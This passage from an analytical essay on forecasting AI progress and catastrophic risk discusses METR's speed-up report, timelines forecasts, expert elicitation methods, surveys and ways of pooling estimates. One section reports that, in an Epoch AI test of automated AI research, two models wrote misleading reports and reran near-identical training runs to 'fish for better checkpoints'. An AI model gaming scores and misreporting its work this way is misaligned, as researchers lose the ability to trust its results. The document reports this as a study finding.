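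Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show competitors how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, called for far more and better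 concrete evidence.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore at least know where information is missing, unlike NASA's senior officials, who did not know what information they lacked about the shuttle's seals.

### From a doubled pace to a date

A doubled pace does not reveal the exponent. At least three futures are compatible with it, and they can be compared by how long the next ten years' worth of progress would take at the old rate:

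| What happens to the pace | Time for ten years' worth of old progress |
|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old rate | 5 years |
| It doubles again every calendar year | 2.5 years |
| It doubles after every two years' worth of old progress | Just under 2 years |

In the last row, each step takes half as long as the one before, so the equation reaches infinity after two years. The first row would fit a one-off gain from giving researchers a good assistant. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a similar ambiguity in public data. Three of its four measures showed progress speeding up, and the best fit was a straight line that jumped and became steeper when reasoning models arrived. Several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

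The pace is more likely to keep doubling if AI systems can do research without much human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this. The researchers gave two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on AI chips to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing baseline. They compared the results with a recent method that human researchers had invented and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 got no real improvement.

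Both models also wrote misleading reports. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check all such work, which would slow research. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but did not match it.

These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted their research, whereas Epoch AI tested models working alone. Epoch AI's test also covered only one invention and excluded Anthropic's latest models, which were not yet public. The test does show that in the summer of 2026 two of the best public models were a long way from replacing researchers on this task, and future groups can repeat it.

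In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a sceptic about near-term superintelligence, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has released less, whereas METR examined only Anthropic. Some of their disagreement may arise because they had data on different companies.

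The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the boldest conclusion from METR's report. Five days after the report appeared, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The group defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given even odds of its arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

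They reached these dates by taking METR's doubling and attributing 80 percent of it to AI. This gave an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of their earlier *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast is therefore subject to METR's uncertainty as well as that of the unknown exponent. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, most of the reason for the revision disappears. The group said it had hurried and might have made modelling errors, though it thought they were unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

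The forecast has also changed a lot for one meant to guide policy. In April the group brought forward its date for automating programming by more than a year (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August it reported little further change and felt somewhat more confident (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Three months later it made its largest revision of the year. Forecasters should revise in response to evidence, but so large a change after a single report suggests that the August forecast was less secure than the group had thought. The group had warned in August that disagreement over how sharply progress would accelerate could produce vastly different predictions.

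A group that collects expert opinion in late 2026 will hear from many experts who have shortened their forecasts. It should not count these forecasts as separate confirmations, because many are reactions to the same report, and most of that report's key evidence is secret. Mowshowitz, who was already worried, thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also distinguishes between when such a system arrives, when it affects the world, when humans can no longer change course, and when everyone is dead. People who say "2027" may mean any of these.

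### What speed implies about catastrophe

METR assessed speed and danger separately in a second document published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

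Carlsmith's six premises give a rough idea of how much the new evidence could change an estimate of existential risk. The measurements of speed bear mainly on his first premise, that people can build advanced enough AI systems, to which he gave 65 percent. Raising that to 100 percent and leaving the other premises unchanged would increase his risk estimate from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether such systems would seek power against their designers' wishes and whether people could stop them, which neither a benchmark index nor a test of research skill measures.

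Faster progress might also change the probabilities of the later premises. It leaves less time to notice and correct a dangerous system, but it could also speed up research on safety and defence. An expert who thinks the pace has doubled should say which effect she expects to be larger, since her estimate of the chance of catastrophe may depend more on that than on the date.

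## Choosing experts and asking them for probabilities

Because nobody is an expert in a catastrophe that has never happened, a group has to recruit people who know about related subjects, and the choice of people changes the answer. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 88 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a median probability of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares this with the tournament's other medians: 3 percent among AI specialists, 2 percent among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75 percent among people who study existential risk in general. The last group had 15 members, and its median was about 12 times the superforecasters'.

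### Who counts as an expert

The people who build a technology know how it works and how it has nearly failed. They also tend to want it to go ahead, and they may know little about what happens after an accidental release. Fouchier could describe every safeguard in his Rotterdam laboratory, but an epidemiologist is better placed to judge whether an escaped virus would spread through a city. The epidemiologist has to take the safeguards on trust, and she may have chosen her field because she thought epidemics were a serious threat.

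Risk analysts can draw an event tree and notice dependencies, such as two generators sharing a fuel tank, but they have to get most of the probabilities from other people. Superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities and have a record of accurate forecasts, but that record comes from questions that were settled fairly soon. They may also be unable to tell a good technical argument from a bad one.

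Credentials aren't enough to tell who will be accurate. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues cite conservation research which found that nobody could pick out the reliable experts in advance, and they recommend a diverse group. Past accuracy on similar questions does help, and some methods give more weight to experts with a good record. For a laboratory-made pandemic, it makes sense to ask virologists about containment and epidemiologists about spread, and to have a risk analyst check whether one mistake could undermine both containment and efforts to limit spread.

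### Common distortions and their remedies

Experts are often overconfident, so their ranges contain the truth less often than they expect. Hemming and colleagues recommend a four-step question for quantities such as the number of laboratory infections in a year. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident she is that the range contains the truth. If she is 70 percent confident in each of ten ranges, about seven should contain the truth. The analyst can then adjust everyone's ranges to the same level of confidence. For instance, the analyst turns a 60 percent range into an 80 percent one by making it a third wider on each side of the best guess.

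Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even an irrelevant one. To counter this, the expert gives her best guess after the two extremes, so that she has to think about evidence for unusual values first. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background data until after the first round. Murray and colleagues, who use a similar procedure for AI risk models, give each expert the full model and background information at the start. Their questions are probably too technical to answer without this material, but the experts may anchor on what they read.

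People also judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call availability. A panel that met the week after a reactor accident would probably give higher estimates than it would have given before the accident. To counter this, organizers can have each expert write down reasons for a low estimate as well as a high one, or recruit people who will have different examples in mind.

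Very small probabilities are the hardest to correct for. Most people have no feeling for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other improbable events and their odds. The examples may have helped people understand small probabilities, or may only have anchored their answers, so it isn't clear which estimates were better.

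Asking for frequencies, such as "in how many of 10,000 cases?", helps because people misread them less often than percentages. Splitting the event into steps that are each likely enough to judge helps more, although the errors in the steps multiply. A panel that still needs a direct estimate of a tiny probability should ask half its members for a frequency and the other half for a percentage. If the two groups' answers differ a thousandfold, the panel does not have a reliable estimate.

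### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group's opinion without holding a meeting. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, an early panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Its task was to estimate how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US ammunition output by three-quarters.

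In a Delphi study, each expert first answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. A facilitator removes the names, summarises the answers and arguments, and sends the summary to everyone. The experts then answer again, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the group's answers has to defend or reconsider it.

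In a series of RAND trials, Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that experts' answers nearly always move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi exercise. The experts may be learning from each other, or the outliers may be tired of defending their answers, which people in the middle never have to do. Six years later RAND, which had invented Delphi, published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*. Sackman judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and thought more rigorous questionnaires should replace it. Anonymity protects a junior expert from the influence of a famous one, but agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the answer is right.

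### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi that adds a discussion and doesn't aim for consensus. It grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Its developers later tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011.

Suppose a panel considers the minister's question about an accidental laboratory infection that starts an influenza pandemic which kills at least a million people before the end of 2035. One member is a virologist.

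1. **Investigate.** She studies the question alone. The facilitator asks her to imagine 10,000 worlds like ours and say in how many of them this pandemic happens. She gives her lowest plausible number, then her highest, then her best guess. The protocol doesn't ask how confident she is in the range, because people find it hard to state a probability about their own probability.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the panel everyone's estimates without names. The median best guess is 20 in 10,000, and hers is 10. In the discussion she realises that she counted only high-containment laboratories, although the question covers all of them. A safety officer brings up the CDC accidents, in which staff unknowingly sent out dangerous material. An epidemiologist points out that many infections would die out before spreading.
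3. **Estimate.** She answers again in private.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the final answers with a formula, so nobody has to negotiate a group figure.

| The virologist's estimate, per 10,000 worlds | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 5 |
| Highest | 100 | 300 |
| Best | 10 | 50 |

These numbers are invented to show how the discussion is meant to work. The virologist started below the median and finished well above it, so she did not simply move towards the group. She changed her estimate partly because she had misread the question, a mistake that more expertise in virology would not have fixed.

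The procedure is practical. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the questions, with no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day. Researchers have already used it on new technologies. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score emerging issues in biological engineering, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used it to ask cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals write malware. However, the evidence that it improves accuracy comes from questions whose answers could be checked, and an estimate that a pandemic has a 50 in 10,000 chance of happening cannot be checked that way.

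### Surveys of AI experts that seem to disagree

Most published figures on expert opinion about AI come from ordinary surveys, in which the experts don't discuss the questions with each other. Three of these surveys appear to have completely different results.

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They published the full results in 2025. Everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, and random subsets each answered one of three questions about extinction.

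A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers a single open question and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", reports that about 3 percent named existential risk. Later, in February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for a probability and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

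| Who answered | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | If machines outperform humans at every task, how likely is an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction? | 38 percent gave at least 10 percent |
| A subset of the same authors | How likely are AI advances to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 47 percent gave at least 10 percent |
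| A different subset | The same, within the next 100 years | 41 percent gave at least 10 percent |
| A different subset | How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause the same outcome? | 51 percent gave at least 10 percent |
| AI researchers (Karanam) | What worries you most about AI? | About 3 percent named existential risk |
| 59 AI safety leaders | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median 25 percent |

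One person could give answers that fit all three surveys. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. 86 percent of the authors Grace and colleagues surveyed thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Karanam's 3 percent is therefore the share of researchers who put extinction first, and it is little evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning whether advanced AI will do what people want, and many of them may have had the same catastrophe in mind.

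The safety leaders' 25 percent figure covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war. They disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not be a bad outcome. Another did not count it as disempowerment if humans deliberately hand over control to AI successors that share their values.

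The AI authors' answers show how much wording matters even when the people are similar. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet 51 percent gave the narrower event at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent for the broader one. With samples of this size, that gap could easily be chance. The effect of wording on dates is too large to be chance. Authors who were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task gave answers about 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116.

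Selection also affects the estimates. Most of the summit's attendees had already decided that existential risk was worth devoting their careers to, so a high median was to be expected. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by describing their survey vaguely in the invitation and paying people $50 to take part. Only 15 percent of those they contacted responded, but only a tenth of the respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. The survey can't separate these explanations, and only the first would be a reason to trust the safety leaders.

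### A predicted vote reported as a probability

Even a well-designed panel can misreport the question it asked. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question more than 300 experts regularly over three years. According to its first report, the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer.

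The institute had described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, and asked the experts what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that each one was closest to reality. The 23 percent was therefore a predicted share of votes, not the probability of a scenario. An expert who felt certain that the rapid scenario would not happen, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to choose it anyway, would have answered 25 percent. An expert who thought it 40 percent likely, but expected only a fifth of the panel to choose it, would have answered 20 percent.

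Asking about votes makes sense because no official body will announce which scenario came true, but the panel can count its own members' opinions. However, nobody can recover the experts' probabilities from the predicted vote shares. The phrase "closest to reality" also means that the rapid scenario could win the vote without most of its details coming true. Readers pointed out both problems, and the institute corrected the report. These problems are a good reason to print the exact question beside every result.

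### The 272-expert study of AI risks

Another large exercise used the Delphi method on AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three online rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could trace, 163 completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks.

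The study covered 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each was in the following five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would take additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". After each of the first two rounds, they saw one another's ratings and anonymous reasons.

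"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of reaching that level by 2030 if no new measures were taken. Dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. With pragmatic measures, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, but all 24 were at 5 percent or more.

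These figures refer to a much milder event than those from the forecasting tournament, though they sound far more alarming. The tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths, and its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Hurricane Katrina would meet this study's financial threshold of $100 billion. At the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use in cost-benefit analysis, that sum is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the study's other threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some AI risks were thought to cause that much damage every year.

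The response format may have raised the numbers as well. People dividing points among categories tend towards an even split, which here would put 20 percent on "catastrophic" for every risk. The highest average in the study was only slightly above that. Averages are also sensitive to a few extreme answers. If nine experts say 2 percent and one says 82 percent, the average is 10 percent.

Saeri and colleagues list several limits of their results. They describe the 10 percent line as a reference level for comparing risks, and note that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. Their panellists were specialists without a forecasting record, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so some averages come from small groups. The researchers also left "pragmatic" efforts undefined, so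 each expert could imagine different policies.

They also warn against combining the 18 figures into one. A single bad event could count under several headings, for instance if a system with dangerous capabilities helped someone build a weapon, so the risks may not be independent. If they were, and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely. The study did not ask for a joint probability.

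Despite these cautions, the paper says in its discussion that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would count as intolerable under many risk frameworks, and it calls for urgent action. The 10 percent line is only a reference level and can't support that conclusion. The ranking of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages, although the top few are too close together to separate.

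### Language models as substitute experts

Careful elicitation is slow and expensive. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and a US assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts over several years. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested whether language models could do the panellists' work. They gave one model five expert roles, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and had a model act as facilitator and pass anonymous summaries between rounds.

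Lorenz and Fritz first ran a test whose answers they could check. They hid one AI system's score on a set of hacking tasks and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Across three sets of tasks, estimates from two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, where 1 would be perfect. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 from guessing the average of the other scores. The correlations collapsed when they removed the names of the AI systems and tasks, because the panellists had been using what they knew about the systems, as human experts would.

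The panellists were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the tasks. Discussion also made the panel look more certain than it should have been. In a study of ransomware, estimates from different roles played by the same model were initially only 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and the gap shrank to 0.5 after they saw the facilitator's summary. Estimates from the same role played by two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five roles played by one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and a group that uses this method should compare several models instead of adding more roles.

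Lorenz and Fritz also used AI models to repeat three studies that had used human experts. On how much AI would help criminals develop malware, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one human panel on average, while the two human panels were nearly 17 points apart. The models agreed less closely with the human experts on the melting of ice sheets. For 2050 with high warming, both models gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 millimetres from the human experts. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody knows yet which estimates are right, and agreement between models and humans would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the models learned from what human experts wrote.

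None of these tests involved a rare catastrophe. An average error of 5 percentage points is excellent when the true score is 40 percent, but it is too large to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Newer models may make smaller errors, but they will have just as few past catastrophes to learn from.

Simulated panels are already useful for finding badly worded questions. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the average ransom were strangely low. According to the briefing, 30 percent of victims pay, and they pay an average of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000 per attack, but the question was about the average among victims who pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. A group could run this kind of check in an afternoon, before using any of its human experts' time.

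## Combining expert estimates and checking their accuracy

Suppose a minister wants one number for the chance of a catastrophe, and five experts separately answer 0.1, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent. Statisticians call combining these answers "pooling". The mean is about 12 percent, the median is 1 percent, and the geometric mean of odds, a less familiar rule, is about 1.6 percent. The choice of rule changes the answer twelvefold from the same five estimates.

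### Three pooling rules

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. She gives each expert a one in five chance of being right, so her own probability is 12.2 percent, and she should use that figure to calculate expected loss. But the mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. The 50 percent estimate contributes 10 of the 12.2 percentage points, and if it had been 1 percent, the mean would have been 2.4 percent. Changing either of the 0.1 percent estimates to one in a billion would hardly affect the mean.

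The median keeps a single extreme estimate from distorting the result, but it doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. If the top two experts had said 90 and 99 percent, the median would still be 1 percent. On a small panel, the median also depends heavily on who is included. Adding two experts at 0.1 percent would lower it to 0.1 percent, and adding two at 50 percent would raise it to 10 percent.

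For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The five experts' odds are 1/999, 1/999, 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0162, which corresponds to a probability of 1.6 percent. This method is also called the logarithmic pool because, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence.

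The logarithmic pool is sensitive to differences between small probabilities, since a step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent counts about as much as a step from 10 percent to 1 percent. This sensitivity is also dangerous, because one very low estimate can dominate the result. If one of the experts at 0.1 percent had said one in a billion, the pooled figure would have dropped from 1.6 to 0.1 percent, and a single estimate of zero makes the pooled figure zero. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed risk assessments applies here, because the smallest estimates are the most likely to rest on an unnoticed mistake, and this rule gives them the most influence.

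The two rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose all five experts learn of a near miss that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each multiplies her odds by ten. The logarithmic pool gives 14 percent whether the analyst pools before or after the update, a property that *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls external Bayesianity. The order matters for the mean, because averaging the updated estimates gives 31 percent, while updating the old average gives 58 percent. The 31 percent calculation fails to update the experts' weights. If one of the experts is right, the near miss makes it more likely to be one of the worried ones, so the analyst should give them more weight when she averages the updated estimates, which also gives 58 percent.

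All three rules give a number between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right answer can lie outside that range when experts know different things. Suppose the starting chance is 1 percent, and each of two experts has found separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. Both say 10 percent, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would say 55 percent. If the two experts had read the same report instead, 10 percent would be right.

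Many forecasters therefore "extremize", which means pushing a pooled forecast towards 0 or 100 percent, whichever is nearer. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites proofs that the simple average is, on the whole, not extreme enough. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that in its model a small push is more likely to help than to harm when experts' information differs. For rare catastrophes, however, extremizing can be badly wrong. Doubling the log-odds turns the two experts' 10 percent into 1.2 percent, when the correct answer was 55 percent. This happens because the method treats 10 percent as a move down from 50 percent, although the experts' evidence had moved them up from 1 percent.

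No single rule for combining estimates is right for every panel. An analyst should choose the rule before seeing the estimates, because choosing it afterward amounts to choosing the result, and she should publish the individual estimates next to the combined one. If the combined estimate will be used to calculate expected loss, the mean is usually the easiest to defend, provided someone has asked the expert who gave the highest estimate for her reasons.

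### Cooke's classical model

All of these calculations give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by their test results. In his classical model, each expert answers the study's main questions and also ten or so test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In one food-safety study, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the correct answer was 200.

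The expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for each quantity. She should expect the truth to fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, above the high value 5 percent of the time, and equally often on either side of the middle one. The analyst then calculates two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. Very roughly, that chance is 7 percent if the truth falls outside the expert's low-to-high range on three questions out of ten, and about 1 in 110,000 if it does so on seven. The second, the information score, measures how narrow her ranges are.

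An expert's weight is the product of their accuracy and information scores, except that anyone below a minimum accuracy score gets no weight. The analyst chooses the minimum that gives the pooled answer its best score on the test questions. Accuracy scores differ much more between experts than information scores do, so a few experts can get nearly all the weight, and sometimes one expert gets all of it.

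There is good reason to test experts, since fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert elicitation*). The World Health Organization used the model to estimate where foodborne diseases come from (*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*), and other groups have used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets.

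It is harder to establish whether the weights improve the pooled answer. In early comparisons, the weighted pool beat the unweighted one in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons measured success with Cooke's own formula, on the same questions used to set the weights. A fair test has to set the weights with some questions and check them with others.

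The first such tests had mixed results. Colson and Cooke (2017) recount in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, removed one question at a time and found that the weighted pool did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. A later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Cooke objected that this method is biased against the weights, and gave a convincing example. One expert says a coin has an 80 percent chance of landing heads, and another says 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the pool gives the removed tail only a 32 percent chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

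Colson and Cooke instead used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. The weighted pool did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the weighted pool did better in 42. They also shuffled experts' answers at random among the members of each panel. Differences in skill were smaller in the shuffled panels than in the real ones, so luck alone does not explain why some experts did better.

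But the new tests still use Cooke's score, and the weighted pools scored higher because their ranges were narrower. Their average statistical accuracy was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A planner budgeting for flood defences may accept slightly lower accuracy in return for narrower ranges, while a safety board that mainly fears surprises might reasonably prefer the wider ones.

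Much of the benefit also comes from averaging the experts' whole probability distributions rather than their middle values. Forty-eight experts answered the ground-beef question, and the average of their middle values was 533. When the analysts averaged the whole distributions and then took the middle of the result, they got close to the true value of 200, with or without weights. Across 570 predictions, averaging the middle values gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as pooling whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with Cooke's weights. So the weights reduced the error by only about another 12 percent. Averaging the ends of ranges is worse still. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts think is wrong.

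Test questions can also give a misleading picture of an expert's accuracy because they often resemble one another. If several ask about the same economic indicator in different regions, one unusual year can make a good expert miss many of them at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found in simulations that the standard score could reject up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should reject 5 percent. By the paper's main estimates, the 18 to 21 test questions in each of three real studies provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

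Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied the weights to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that weighting can help, but nobody can guarantee in advance that it will. The case for weighting is strongest when some panellists may be very unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that, in groups of language models, the advantage of Cooke's weights became clearer once unreliable models joined.

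For a rare catastrophe, the model is most useful for the early steps of an event tree. A virologist can take a test on infection rates and equipment failures to check whether her ranges are too narrow, but ten questions about such ordinary quantities give almost no information about whether she can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

### When experts make the same mistake

Pooling works because experts' errors partly cancel, and they cancel less if the experts all learned from the same textbook. If the errors of *n* equally good experts have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if they were independent. They are therefore worth this many independent experts:

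n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one household, and Calleo's correction for similar test questions is closely related.

| Number of experts | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

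If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts provide about as much information as three independent experts, and even a million would provide no more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent experts would. Recruiting people who are likely to make different mistakes helps much more than adding similar experts. For example, if errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each profession and none between professions, five virologists and five safety engineers provide as much information as about 4.5 independent experts, which is more than a hundred virologists would provide.

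Language models agreed with one another much more closely than AI researchers did about the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers, in November 2026, one of the questions on this risk that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

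Kauk says that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Nobody should therefore believe that the average answer is accurate to within about one percentage point, as it would be if the answers were independent and unbiased. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones, perhaps because they share more training data, so the models' estimates could move closer together every year without becoming more accurate.

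The researchers' answers varied widely, but they may still not be independent, since many of the researchers have read the same papers. The spread also makes the combined estimate depend heavily on the pooling method. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so a journalist could report either figure as the researchers' view.

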